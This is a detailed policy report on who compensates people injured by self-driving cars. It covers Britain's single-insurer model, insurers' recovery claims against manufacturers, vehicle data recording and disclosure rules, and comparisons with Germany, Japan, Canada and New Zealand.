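An insurer with a good case may still decide not to sue. If injured people sue a manufacturer and lose, a special rule usually protects them from paying its legal costs. Hogan Lovells points out that insurers do not have this protection, and that a manufacturer may be more comfortable fighting an insurer in public than fighting an injured customer.

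NFU Mutual, a British insurer, made a similar complaint in a response quoted in the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022). It said that manufacturers have "war-chests" for defending claims that could damage their brands, and can drag out a case because the insurer has already paid the victim. Smaller insurers might be unable to afford the litigation, or might find small claims not worth the cost.

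A simple formula shows the problem. Let *C* be the compensation the insurer has paid, *p* its chance of winning, and *K* the two sides' combined legal costs. If the loser pays all the costs, the insurer's expected net cost from suing is:

net cost = *C* − *pC* + (1 − *p*)*K*

The formula leaves out any surplus because that belongs to the victim. Suppose the combined legal costs are £200,000. If the insurer has a 60% chance of winning in the cyclist's case, its expected net cost is £350,000 − £210,000 + £80,000 = £220,000. With a 30% chance, it is £385,000, more than the £350,000 the insurer would lose by not suing.

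Suing pays only if *p* is greater than *K*/(*C* + *K*). The table applies this to three illustrative cases, each with legal costs of £200,000.

| Claim against the manufacturer | Compensation paid | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|
| One broken wrist | £5,000 | 98% |
| The injured cyclist | £350,000 | 36% |
| 100 broken wrists caused by the same fault | £500,000 | 29% |

Suing a manufacturer over one broken wrist makes no sense for an insurer. But an insurer that can trace 100 such injuries to the same fault can prove the defect once and spread the cost across the claims. Morgan sees this as the advantage of giving these claims to insurers. It favours large insurers, which handle many crashes involving the same model. A small insurer with three such claims may have to write them off unless it can pursue them jointly with other insurers.

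### Who bears the loss if recovery fails

Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 self-driving cars and pays £10 million a year, or £100 per car, for crashes caused by defective software. If it recovers £7 million from the manufacturer and spends £1 million doing so, motorists' premiums must cover £4 million, or £40 per car. If it recovers only £1 million and spends £500,000, premiums must cover £9.5 million, or £95 per car, so motorists pay almost the full cost of the manufacturer's defects.

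Low recovery also creates a form of moral hazard, because it weakens the manufacturer's financial reason to make its cars safer. Suppose the manufacturer could prevent all these crashes by spending £3 million a year on better testing. The testing is worthwhile, since it would prevent £10 million of harm. A manufacturer that expects to repay £7 million has a financial reason to do it, but one that expects to repay £1 million does not, unless it has some reason other than liability.

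Hogan Lovells warns that a manufacturer may not hear about a crash until the insurer has settled with the victim. In the meantime, the same fault could injure more people.

Premiums put some of this pressure back on manufacturers. Insurers can charge more for a model that crashes often or, as NFU Mutual reminded the Law Commissions, refuse to cover it. A private buyer may not notice an extra £95 a year on an expensive car, but the operator of a 5,000-car taxi fleet would probably notice an extra £475,000.

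Regulation is likely to matter more than lawsuits, because a manufacturer whose cars lose their authorisation under the 2024 Act could lose far more than it would in court. Regulation could also help insurers with their claims. The Law Commissions thought a regulator's finding against a company would be "highly influential" in a civil claim, though it would not decide the outcome. Most of this regulatory system is not yet in force.

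Concern for their reputation gives manufacturers a reason to fight claims that would label their cars defective, but also a reason to promise buyers that they will pay. *The Future of Auto Claims*, by the insurance software company Guidewire, reports that Mercedes-Benz and Volvo have publicly committed to accepting liability when their self-driving systems are active and operating within set conditions. It gives no terms for these commitments, and a British insurer cannot work out from a general promise how much it would get back or how quickly.

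A manufacturer could agree by contract to refund 80% of every claim that arises while its system is driving, without arguing over defects. Both sides would save money by avoiding legal costs. In the cyclist's case, the insurer's net cost would be £70,000, compared with an average of £220,000 if it sued with a 60% chance of winning. The manufacturer would pay £280,000 under the contract, compared with an average of £360,000 if it faced a 60% chance of owing £400,000 in damages and £200,000 in legal costs.

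Manufacturers have less reason to sign such a contract for small claims because they know insurers are unlikely to sue. They might still sign because they need insurers willing to cover their cars. Manufacturers might also sell the insurance themselves, as Hogan Lovells expected some to do. A manufacturer that insures its own cars pays for its own defects without any recovery claim, although it can still pass the cost on to customers through higher prices.

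### What insurers said in 2026

There is no record of how often recovery succeeds. No vehicles had been listed as of May 2026, so insurers had no section 2 payments to recover.

At an industry event in London on 10 June 2026, an audience member asked whether insurers would pursue recoveries all the way down the supply chain to software developers. Jess Scaife, director of technical motor and injury claims at Intact Insurance, replied that motor insurers were not yet ready for the liability and recovery problems that self-driving cars bring (Hughes, 2026, *Intact's Scaife unpicks software liability in motor claims*).

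Insurance Times' *Industry experts warn autonomous vehicles are creating major uncertainty* reports on an industry panel that repeatedly discussed crashes in which a person and the software share control. Who was in control matters a great deal when an insurer tries to recover its payout from the manufacturer. One speaker said insurers would increasingly have to assess a car's software and hardware, which requires skills that motor underwriters have seldom needed.

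Insurers also lack some of the legal help that the 2024 Act is meant to provide. The manufacturer often holds the evidence an insurer needs to claim against it. *Introduction of driverless vehicles*, by the law firm HCR Law, says the Act's data-sharing duties will not take effect until 2027 and predicts uncertainty in the meantime about how insurers will pursue claims arising from trial vehicles.

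## The data needed to settle a self-driving car claim

Britain's single-insurer model saves victims from working out which insurer to approach, but a motor insurer that receives a claim involving a self-driving car first has to find out whether the car or a person was driving. This determines whether section 2 of the 2018 Act applies, whether the person in the driving seat can claim, and whether the insurer may be able to pursue the manufacturer.

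Insurers now rely heavily on drivers' accounts. The Department for Transport expects them to be less useful for self-driving cars, because a person who has handed over control may not have been watching the road, and a driverless taxi on its way to pick up a passenger may be empty. Drivers may also have a strong reason to blame the car. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission give the example of a crash that kills a motorcyclist. A human driver could go to prison for many years, but if the car was driving itself, the company responsible for the system could face regulatory sanctions instead.

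The insurer therefore needs evidence from the car quickly. NFU Mutual told the Commissions that court rules set strict time limits for investigating liability after a crash, and that missing them can cost the insurer money. Without the data, an insurer might have to accept or deny liability before it knew whether the person or the car was driving.

### What the car records

Many cars already have an event data recorder. When the car decelerates sharply, the recorder stores details such as speed, braking and airbag deployment for a short period around a crash. International rules exclude the time, the place and the vehicle's identity from this data, because the recorder is meant to help authorities study patterns of crashes, and it cannot show who was liable for a particular crash.

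Self-driving cars need a second recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. TRL, a British transport research company, compares it to an aircraft's black box. The specification comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle standards Britain and many other countries use. The first version was part of a regulation that took effect in January 2021 and covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways.

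UNECE's vehicle forum endorsed broader guidance in June 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)*, 2025). The drafters then moved this guidance into an annex of a general regulation on automated driving, which the forum adopted on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The new regulation, number 185 (GlobalAutoRegs), makes the recorder compulsory and requires manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026).

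The recorder stores timestamps, which are short lines of text that log routine events, and time-series data, which are fuller readings from the period around a safety-critical event.

| | Timestamps | Time-series data |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Routine events while the system is in use, and any detected collision | A safety-critical event, such as a collision |
| Typical content | Self-driving starts or stops; a human brakes, accelerates or steers; an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends; the car detects a collision | Sensor data; the car's motion; the acceleration, braking and steering that the software requested |
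| Main use in a claim | Showing whether the car was driving itself | Showing how and why the crash happened |

In the case of the cyclist hit at dusk, the timestamps might show that self-driving started at 16:31, an emergency manoeuvre began at 16:47:08, and the car detected a collision one second later. If no human touched the controls in between, the insurer knows that the car was driving itself. But the timestamps don't show why the car turned across the cycle lane. An engineer would need the sensor data to see whether the car had detected the cyclist, and the steering and braking requests to see how the software responded. The insurer may be able to pay the cyclist based on the timestamps alone, but it will usually need the time-series data too if it wants to recover the money from the manufacturer.

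Some accidents may leave little data. The Law Commissions warned that the lane-keeping version could miss "soft" collisions, for example with motorcyclists. A self-driving car can also cause a crash without touching anything. If it ignores a temporary road sign, other drivers may swerve to avoid it and hit each other. The Association of British Insurers' *Data Sharing Principles* (2024) calls for cars to record such near misses, and rejects airbag deployment as the trigger for storing data because many collisions would not set off the airbags. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UNECE working group was still discussing near misses in March 2026.

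The length of the recording also matters. According to a proposed amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the working group agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. The Association of British Insurers had asked for data from at least 30 seconds before an accident to 15 seconds after. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 400 metres in 30 seconds and about 94 metres in seven.

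The difference matters most when the car has just handed control back to a human. The lane-keeping rules give the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over, so seven seconds of images could begin after the request. DAC Beachcroft's *Call for Evidence*, the law firm's response to the Department for Transport, cites a study in which drivers steered erratically for up to 40 seconds after taking over. A timestamp showing that self-driving stopped five seconds before the impact may therefore leave much in dispute. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (2026), which represents claimants' lawyers, wants the company responsible for the system to remain liable until a safe handover is complete.

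### Location data

The 2018 Act contains no rules on how long companies must keep vehicle data or whether they must share it. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission made two recommendations to fill this gap in their 2022 report.

Recommendation 73 deals with collecting and storing data. At a minimum, a car would have to record the date, time and location whenever self-driving starts or stops, the car asks a human to take over, or it detects a collision. The lane-keeping regulation requires the date and time but not the location, which UNECE left out because of privacy concerns.

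Location matters because witnesses often know exactly where a crash happened but only roughly when. Suppose a car's mirror clips a cyclist too gently for the car to detect a collision. She remembers the junction but can only say it happened between 5:10 and 5:20. The car's records show that self-driving stopped at 5:14 and didn't restart that evening. Without a location, nobody can tell whether the car or a human was driving when the mirror hit her. If the records also show that self-driving stopped at a roundabout half a mile before the junction, a human was driving when the car reached her.

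Sixty-seven of the 85 people and organisations that answered the Law Commissions' question on location agreed with the proposal. Insurers said location data would also help them detect fraud, and a respondent from Acromas Insurance warned that self-driving cars would be uninsurable without the data. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, which represents carmakers, accepted the idea in principle, subject to privacy safeguards, and noted that German law already required location data.

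Oxbotica, a developer of self-driving software, was one of only two respondents to object to the proposal. It said that some self-driving vehicles do not use GPS, and GPS does not work in places such as underground car parks. It also feared that the police could search the records to see which vehicles had been in a particular place. Direct Line, an insurer, wanted the proposal to go further, with cars recording their location the whole time they were driving themselves. That would make it easier to confirm that a car was at the scene, but would also create a record of every self-driven journey.

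The insurers' argument for location data seems to have gained support at the UN. The Department for Transport reported in 2025 that the draft of the general regulation required a location for each timestamp.

### Why 39 months

People injured in Britain usually have three years to bring a claim. The Law Commissions first proposed keeping the data for three years too, but consultees pointed out that many claims arrive on or just before the deadline. The Commissions added three months to give the insurer time to request the data and the company time to find them, according to the Scottish Law Commission's summary of the joint report. The 39 months run from the date of the recording, as the law firm BLM notes in an article on Mondaq.

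Manufacturers objected to the cost. The lane-keeping regulation requires room for only 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use. SMMT called three years "disproportionate" and suggested shortening the time limit for claims instead. But the cost depends heavily on which data companies have to keep. MLex's *UK report on automated cars spotlights major data-protection questions ahead* puts the number of timestamps at about 5,000 a year, which gives:

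5,000 × 3.25 years = 16,250 timestamps

If each took up 100 bytes, to pick an illustrative figure, the total would be about 1.6 megabytes per car, less than many phone photos. Richer data take far more space. Five AI, a developer, estimated that recording a megabyte per minute of driving would produce about a terabyte over three years, which it considered manageable. That estimate implies roughly 15 hours of driving a day.

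Cheap storage does less to answer the privacy objection. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, doubted that keeping such data for years could be proportionate under the right to privacy, since most of the records would never be relevant to a claim.

But 39 months is far too short for some victims. For injured children, the three-year limit starts only when they turn 18, so a child hit at five could claim up to 16 years later. The Motor Insurers' Bureau suggested keeping the data for 21 years, which would cover even a newborn. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers proposes preserving only the data about incidents that could lead to a claim, until legal proceedings end. This would avoid storing every car's records for decades, but it depends on somebody knowing that an incident has happened. A child's parents might report a crash at once, but a soft collision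 that the car did not detect could go unnoticed until after the records were deleted.

Records can also be deleted before an insurer sues to recover its money. Suppose a crash happens in March 2028, the victim claims in February 2031, and the insurer settles in early 2033. The insurer then has two years to bring its recovery claim, so it could sue the manufacturer as late as 2035. But the company could have deleted its records in June 2031. The insurer would presumably still have whatever it had obtained for the victim's claim, but if it had asked only for the timestamps, it might be unable to prove a defect. The minimum data in recommendation 73 do not include sensor readings, so the 39-month period would do little to protect the evidence that recovery depends on most.

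### Who has to hand over the data

Recommendation 74 would legally require whoever controls the data to disclose them to insurers when they are needed to decide a claim "fairly and accurately". According to the Scottish Law Commission's summary, this duty would give companies a clear legal basis for sharing the data. It would also prevent a manufacturer from steering customers towards its preferred insurer by refusing to give data to the others.

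The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows ministers to include data-sharing requirements in the rules for authorising vehicles and licensing operators, but does not impose this duty itself. Permits for driverless passenger services can contain similar conditions, so an operator in a pilot might have to share data before the rest of the Act takes effect.

The government accepted both recommendations in August 2022 but was still working out how to apply them in December 2025. In a call for evidence that month, the Department for Transport said it would consider requiring companies to keep data for 39 months and share it with insurers where necessary. It planned to consult the public later on detailed proposals for data retention.

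The call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026. Around then, Hogan Lovells' *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation* described the duty as accepted in principle, with its mechanism and scope still undecided. The UN regulation has since settled much of what cars must record, but Britain has to decide who can see the records. Without a legal duty, insurers would have to negotiate agreements with the companies that hold the data, and might need customers to consent through their policies.

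Of 80 respondents to the Law Commissions, 63 supported a duty to disclose data. But the Law Commissions noted that insurers and manufacturers disagreed about which data the duty should cover.

Insurers want quick access to a fixed minimum set of data. The Association of British Insurers asks for it on the day of the request or the next day, in a standard format that claims staff can read without hiring an expert. It wants companies to store the data online as well as in the car, because a bad crash could destroy the car's copy. In an earlier joint response, the association and Thatcham Research said that the 2018 Act would be "unworkable in practice" without data showing who was driving. They proposed that a neutral third party hold the data, because manufacturers sometimes had incentives to obscure data in the past.

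Manufacturers generally accept that insurers need to know whether the car was driving itself. They object to the word "necessary", which SMMT said could let insurers demand almost anything. SMMT preferred the French approach, which limits disclosure to data strictly necessary to establish whether the system was driving, or how a human took back control, so that victims can be compensated. Some of the data could also reveal how the software works, which developers may regard as a trade secret.

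The manufacturers also worried that insurers would use the victim's claim to look for evidence for a product liability claim against them. This fear is reasonable, because insurers need that evidence to recover what they paid the victim. A rule that limited insurers to the timestamps would still let them pay victims promptly, but it would make it harder for them to recover the money from the companies whose software had failed. Motorists would then bear more of the cost through their premiums. The same conflict of interest could arise over an AI system's logs if the company that holds them might have to pay for the harm.

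Some carmakers, including Renault and Stellantis, said they should share data only with the consent of the vehicle's owner or registered keeper. The Law Commissions had not proposed a consent requirement because owners who had caused a crash themselves might refuse. The Association of British Insurers adds that the person in the driving seat may be dead, badly hurt, uninsured or driving a hired vehicle. A legal duty to disclose would serve victims better than a consent rule, although it would have to specify which data must be disclosed.

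Privacy law complicates any such duty. The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, found it unclear which organisation would be the data controller, with overall control over how the recorder's data are used. The government's plans then mentioned both insurers and manufacturers. The regulator later pointed out that a self-driving car may collect personal data about passengers and pedestrians as well as its owner, and that it is hard to inform pedestrians. Separate rules on electronic communications may restrict the use of location data without consent. The Law Commissions had suggested that a public security exception might apply, but DAC Beachcroft objected that it was still untested and undefined.

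### If the data are missing

Claimants' lawyers object that recommendation 74 would let an insurer see the data before deciding whether to contest a claim, but would give no such right to the injured person, who has to prove that the car was driving itself. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers wants victims and their lawyers to have a statutory right of access too.

It also proposes that if nobody discloses the data, the law should presume the car was driving itself, so section 2 would apply. The cyclist would then not have to prove what happened inside a computer she cannot inspect, or that a driver was negligent. This seems fair to her, because she has no influence over whether the records survive.

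The presumption would work less well as an incentive to share data, because the insurer would have to pay the claim but the manufacturer usually holds the data. A manufacturer could even benefit from withholding it, since the insurer would pay the victim without getting the evidence it needed to recover the money. One remedy, which goes beyond the association's proposal, would be to apply the same presumption when the insurer claims against a company that has withheld data. The insurer would still have to prove a defect or negligence, but the company could not deny that its system had been driving.

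The presumption would also give someone who crashed while driving manually a reason to destroy the recorder or refuse to cooperate. They would normally get nothing for their own injuries, but could receive full compensation if the records disappeared. The presumption would be safer if it did not protect people responsible for the loss of the data.

Some disputes will continue even with access to data. DAC Beachcroft expects greater reliance on data to add storage and expert analysis costs, cause delays, and lead to arguments over whether courts should admit the evidence. Its comments concern regulators' investigations, but injury claims that depend on the same records could run into similar problems.

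### Data for setting premiums

Insurers would also like vehicle data for setting premiums, but there is much less agreement about this. To decide a claim, an insurer needs a detailed record of one event that identifies the car. To set premiums, it needs data from many cars, including those that have never crashed, so that it can work out how often accidents happen for a given amount of driving. A duty to share data only when someone makes a claim would not give insurers this wider data.

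The Department for Transport treats pricing as a separate question. It asked for evidence on whether companies should have to share data for purposes beyond deciding who is liable for a self-driving car's own crash, such as pricing or investigating a crash between two other vehicles that a self-driving car may have caused. Manufacturers have said the amount of data they disclose must be proportionate to its purpose.

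Even the Association of British Insurers leaves pricing data out of its main demand. It calls this data a "significant albeit separate issue" and expects some insurers to make their own agreements with manufacturers. Treating the issue separately may be a sensible way to secure the data that victims need first. But individual agreements could give the best pricing information to a few large insurers, or to insurers that manufacturers own. Recommendation 74 is meant to prevent that kind of favouritism in claims, but nothing equivalent yet exists for pricing.

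DAC Beachcroft suggests that requests for data for purposes other than deciding liability should cover as little data as possible, have a clear legal basis and be subject to oversight, with anonymisation as one safeguard. But location data is difficult to anonymise, because a record without a name can still identify the car's owner if it shows the car outside the same house every night.

Pooled figures might avoid some of these problems. The 2024 Act requires the government to monitor how self-driving vehicles perform, and the insurers' association suggests a neutral database as one way to do this. Insurers would contribute their claims data. If the database also recorded how far each model had driven itself, a small insurer could compare crash rates without seeing anyone's journeys.

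## How Germany, Japan, Canada and New Zealand compensate road victims

A British insurer is liable under section 2 only if the car was driving itself, so the victim's claim can depend on the car's records. Whether the car was driving itself matters less to victims in other countries. Germany and Japan hold whoever runs a car responsible for the injuries it causes. Canadian insurers have proposed a scheme close to the British one. New Zealand pays victims from a public fund and bars most injury lawsuits.

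### Germany

Section 7 of the German *Road Traffic Act* makes a vehicle's keeper liable if anyone is killed or injured, or any property is damaged, while the vehicle is in operation. The keeper is the person who has the use of the car and pays its running costs, usually the owner. The keeper is liable even if the driver was careful or the software was faulty. An injured cyclist has to show that the car hurt her, but doesn't have to show who or what was steering it. The main exception is force majeure, an outside event so extraordinary that no reasonable care could have prevented it.

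In Germany, vehicle keepers must carry liability insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The insurer therefore pays first, as in Britain, but it pays because its customer is liable, whereas a British insurer is liable in its own right. This let Germany allow self-driving cars without creating a new compensation scheme. According to the law firm CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, general traffic liability rules still largely govern cases involving these cars.

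Luik and Kinkar (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Contractual Liability*, point out that EU law harmonises compulsory motor insurance, but that a fully autonomous car may have no liable driver for the policy to cover. Germany already closes most of this gap through keeper liability, but not every European country can do the same. Luik and Kinkar would adapt existing insurance to the new risks rather than create a parallel scheme for self-driving cars.

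German law gives less protection to the person in the driving seat. Section 8 of the Road Traffic Act excludes anyone who was "active in the operation" of the vehicle, and the Act treats a person who switches on an automated driving function as the driver even while the software steers. If the software then crashes the car, that person probably has no strict liability claim against the keeper, and must rely on cover bought separately or sue the manufacturer. In Britain the same person could claim from the car's insurer. A passenger in a driverless taxi is better protected, because the operator cannot exclude or limit its liability for injuries to paying passengers.

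Strict liability in Germany has a ceiling. For ordinary driving it is €5 million per event for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property. Parliament doubled both figures for cars driving themselves, to €10 million and €2 million. If the claims exceed the ceiling, everyone's compensation falls by the same proportion. Suppose a self-driving car causes a pile-up with €12.5 million of injuries:

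€10 million ÷ €12.5 million = 80%

A cyclist with losses of €400,000 would receive €320,000. To recover the other €80,000, she would have to prove fault or a product defect, because the ceiling does not apply to those claims. The ceiling also seems to offer insurers little protection against correlated losses, because it limits what a keeper owes per event, and a software fault that caused 1,000 separate crashes would presumably count as 1,000 events.

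Germany has gone further than Britain on data. Its current law, the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, requires the keeper of a driverless car to store 13 kinds of data, including the car's position, its speed, the software version, the times when self-driving started and stopped, and any commands sent to the car from outside. The keeper must store the data after accidents, near misses, unplanned swerves, malfunctions and interventions by the human supervisor the law requires.

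If the car was involved in the accident, anyone who needs these data to bring, pay or contest a claim can demand them from the keeper. This includes victims, whom the British proposal leaves out. The right does not apply to the manufacturer, whose duty is to build the car so that the keeper can store the data. A taxi company could probably comply easily, but a private owner might not know how.

Germany's 2017 reform set separate rules for cars that still need a driver on hand, requiring them to record position and time whenever control passed between the driver and the system. These records are kept for six months, or three years if the car was in an accident. France keeps data for six years after an accident with injuries and one year after other accidents, according to *Preparing Québec for the arrival of connected and automated vehicles* (2022), an issues paper by Québec's financial regulator,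 the AMF. The paper adds that manufacturers cannot refuse access on grounds of industrial secrecy. Retention rules that depend on accidents, like the proposal from British claimants' lawyers, fail if nobody notices the accident.

In Germany, an insurer that has paid a victim can pursue the manufacturer only through a negligence or product liability claim, as in Britain. Germany's strict liability rule therefore helps the victim but does not make it easier for the insurer to recover its money.

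### Japan

Japan reaches a similar result through the burden of proof. Its Automobile Liability Security Act of 1955 applies to the "operator", the person who controls a car's use and benefits from it, normally the owner or a transport company. If the car kills or injures someone else, the operator is liable unless they can prove three things:

- the operator and the driver both took due care;
- the victim, or a third party other than the driver, was at fault;
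- the car had no structural defect or malfunction.

The third condition matters most for self-driving cars. If faulty software caused the crash, the operator cannot show that the car was free of defects, and so remains liable however careful they were. The victim does not have to prove the defect, and the operator is liable even if the cause of the defect is never found.

Japan's automobile liability Act requires every operator to buy insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. For each victim, the policy pays up to ¥30 million for a death, ¥40 million for the most severe disabilities and ¥1.2 million for other injuries. Most motorists buy voluntary insurance for larger claims, since the operator's liability is not capped at these amounts. If the driver fled or had no insurance, a government programme funded by compulsory premiums pays up to the same amounts. The Act does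 not cover property damage, so the owner of a wrecked shopfront must prove negligence or a product defect.

In March 2018 a study group at Japan's transport ministry considered whether these rules could still work for automated driving. The first of its three options was to keep the operator's liability and make it easier for insurers to recover from manufacturers. The second was to keep that liability but have manufacturers pay part of the compulsory premium in advance. The third was to create a new no-fault liability for companies that supply self-driving systems. The group chose the first option, and the government adopted it the following month.

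The choice protected victims with very little new law, but it left insurers with a difficult route to recovering their payouts from manufacturers. To help, the group suggested installing recorders in cars, using recall notices as evidence of defects, and having insurers and manufacturers cooperate. Insurers would still have to prove a defect under Japan's product liability law. The rejected premium option would have avoided that proof, because manufacturers would have contributed whether or not anyone could trace a particular crash to their software. But someone would have had to decide each manufacturer's share before there was much claims experience.

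The group also dealt with hacking. If a criminal takes over a car whose operator had kept its security up to date, the victim can turn to the government programme, as they can after an accident involving a stolen car. The Act covers only injuries to other people, so an owner hurt by their own self-driving car must rely on voluntary injury insurance or a claim against the manufacturer.

Private insurers have filled some of the remaining gaps. In 2017 Tokio Marine & Nichido, one of Japan's largest insurers, began adding a pay-first clause to its motor policies. Under this clause, it compensates victims even if its customer turns out not to be liable, then seeks to recover the money from whoever was. But an insurer can withdraw a contractual clause like this, and the clause helps only people hit by that insurer's customers.

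The study group considered a transition from about 2020 to 2025, during which conventional and self-driving cars would share the road. Both are still on the road now that this period has ended, so the group's main reason for keeping operators liable still holds.

### Canada

Canadian provinces regulate motor insurance, and the policies they prescribe mostly assume that a human caused the crash. In 2018 the Insurance Bureau of Canada, which represents private insurers, proposed a single policy covering both the driver and the automated technology. The insurer would compensate injured people "regardless of whether the human operator or automated technology was in control" (the bureau, quoted in Contant, 2018, *Insurers weigh in on how automated vehicles should be covered*). The law firm BLG's *Insuring Automated Vehicles* (2018) likens the proposal to the British regime.

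The bureau set out the terms in a presentation to transport officials, the Canadian Council of Motor Transport Administrators' *The Future of Roads and Road Safety* (2019). The policy would cover crashes caused by hacking but limit cover if someone had failed to install a safety-critical update. Two of the terms for recovery differ from Britain's. The insurer could recover from the manufacturer only above a deductible, an amount it would bear itself, and both sides could use binding arbitration instead of going to court.

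These terms pull in opposite directions. With compensation *C*, combined legal costs *K* and a deductible *D*, the chance of winning that makes a claim worth bringing becomes:

*K* ÷ (*C* − *D* + *K*)

Suppose an insurer has paid a victim $350,000 and can recover anything above a $50,000 deductible from the manufacturer. If the loser pays the legal costs, the insurer needs a 40% chance of winning to justify a $200,000 court case, but only about 6% to justify a $20,000 arbitration. It can never recover a $5,000 claim for a broken wrist, because the claim is below the deductible. With these illustrative figures, arbitration would make the manufacturer pay for large losses more often, but it would never pay for small ones, even if the same fault had broken hundreds of wrists. Applying the deductible once per defect instead of once per claim would solve that problem.

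The bureau also wanted the law to require manufacturers to give owners or insurers the data needed to determine what caused a collision, whether the car was in manual or automated mode, and how the person had interacted with the technology. This data goes beyond a record of who was driving, and would help insurers recover what they paid out as well as settle the victim's claim.

No province appears to have adopted the proposal. The joint body of Canadian insurance regulators reviewed it alongside the British Act in 2021, according to BLG (2021). A year later, the AMF was still asking whether a similar solution could suit Québec. On its web page *The Future of Insurance*, the Insurance Bureau of Canada still calls for provincial laws to change.

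Ontario would be the obvious place to start. By June 2025 it had approved 15 organisations to test driverless vehicles, but the pilot programme expires in October 2027 (Forster, 2026, *A future of driverless rides draws closer*). Waymo announced in October 2026 that it would begin tests in Toronto with a driver at the wheel, and it hopes to carry passengers in 2028 (Reynolds, 2026, *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto under pilot program for self-driving vehicles*). People hurt by automated machines must still work out whom to sue. A lawyer interviewed in *Autonomous winter machines are here. Ontario's liability law is still catching up* (Hendry, 2026) lists negligence, statutory duties and product liability as the relevant rules. Possible defendants include the operator, the property owner, the manufacturer, the software developer and the maintenance company.

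Ontario drivers' policies also pay accident benefits regardless of fault, but rules that took effect in 2026 narrowed that protection. Some pedestrians and cyclists who were once covered by a driver's policy may no longer qualify, according to Global News' *Ontario’s new auto insurance rules now in effect*. Alberta is moving to broaden no-fault protection. In November 2026 its government introduced the last bill for a system that limits lawsuits against at-fault drivers (Kavanagh, 2026, *Compensation without the courts coming to Alberta in final auto insurance bill*). This system reforms motor insurance in general rather than introducing the single policy that the bureau proposed.

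Québec doesn't need a single policy for injuries because a public insurer, the Société de l'assurance automobile du Québec, already compensates everyone hurt in a car accident, regardless of fault. Private insurers cover only property damage. The province bans most self-driving vehicles outside approved pilot projects, where the government can require the manufacturer, distributor or promoter to reimburse the public insurer for injuries. Victims are therefore sure of compensation even when the company bears the cost. The AMF, Québec's financial regulator, asked what kind of insurance a manufacturer could buy to cover these reimbursements but did not answer the question.

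### New Zealand

New Zealand applies the no-fault principle to almost every accident, not only those on the road. Since 1974 a public scheme, now run by the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), has paid for injuries regardless of who caused them. An injured cyclist receives treatment, rehabilitation and, if she cannot work, 80% of her earnings up to a maximum. She may get a lump sum for permanent impairment, but not the damages for pain and suffering that a British court would award. To claim, she must show that an accident injured her. She is covered whether or not a car was involved, though that affects which of ACC's accounts pays.

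In return, the Accident Compensation Act 2001 bars people from suing for compensation for any injury the scheme covers. This protects manufacturers as well as drivers. Courts can still award exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct, but the Supreme Court decided in 2010 that the defendant must have consciously run the risk, not just been careless. People can also sue over damaged property, which ACC does not cover.

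New Zealand motorists fund compensation for road injuries through levies on vehicle licences and petrol. ACC sets these levies to cover the lifetime cost of each year's injuries, so that future motorists do not pay for past crashes. The petrol levy rises roughly with distance driven, but an electric robotaxi pays none of it. A country that relied on a petrol levy would need another way to charge heavily used electric self-driving fleets.

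A manufacturer whose software injures New Zealanders will normally owe neither them nor ACC anything for their injuries. The manufacturer in the earlier example, which could prevent £10 million of harm with £3 million of testing, would expect to repay nothing in New Zealand, so its incentive to test would have to come from regulation, recalls and reputation. Liability elsewhere probably helps too, since a company that sells the same software in California or Germany can be sued there. New Zealand can rely on other countries' courts because it is a small market, but this would not work if every country did it.

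A fund can restore some of the incentive through the levies it charges. From 2015 ACC charged lower licence levies for cars with better crash safety ratings, which gave buyers a small reason to prefer them. The government ended this in 2019, partly because poorer households tended to own the older cars with the highest levies. A levy on the manufacturer of a self-driving system, based on its injury record, would avoid that objection, although the manufacturer could pass some of the cost on to customers.

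### The schemes compared

The Canadian column describes the insurers' proposal, not existing law.

| | Britain | Germany | Japan | Canada (proposal) | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | Car's insurer | Keeper's insurer | Operator's insurer | Car's insurer | ACC, a public body |
| What the victim proves | A listed car caused the accident while driving itself | The car caused harm while in operation | The car's operation caused the injury | The car caused the collision | An accident caused the injury |
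| Caps | None for injury; £1.2 million for property | Strict liability when self-driving: €10 million for injury, €2 million for property | Compulsory cover: ¥30 million for death, ¥40 million for severe disability | No figure proposed | Benefits fixed by law |
| Recovery from the manufacturer | Insurer must prove negligence or a defect | Insurer must prove negligence or a defect | Insurer must prove negligence or a defect | Above a deductible, with binding arbitration | Normally none |
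| Data duties | Sharing and 39-month storage under consideration | Keeper of a driverless car must store data and disclose them for claims | Cars must have a recorder; insurers rely on cooperation for access | Manufacturers would share data by law | None specific to self-driving claims |
| Source of funds | Motor premiums | Motor premiums | Motor premiums | Motor premiums | Licence and petrol levies |

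Victims can be paid promptly without the British design. Germany and Japan achieve much the same result for pedestrians by making the vehicle's keeper or operator liable, and victims there do not have to prove that the software was in control. Britain could not simply rely on its existing law, because that law bases liability on a driver's carelessness. The British Act adds cover for the person in the driving seat and uncapped injury compensation.

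The three insurance systems in force share a weakness, which is that they pay the victim without proof of a defect but require the insurer to prove one to recover its payment. Only the Canadian proposal changes the procedure for recovery, and only Québec's pilot rules let a public payer bill the manufacturer.

### Evidence on speed, cost and safety

None of these countries appears to have published figures on how quickly, or at what cost, it compensates people hurt by self-driving cars. Few such vehicles carry the public there, and accidents have been rare. In October 2023 a driverless cart in Eiheiji, part of the first Japanese service of its kind, hit a parked bicycle at low speed. Nobody was hurt, so the accident did not test the compulsory insurance. The German government must evaluate its 2021 law on driverless cars, but the law requires the evaluation to focus mainly on technical development,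 data protection and the results of trials.

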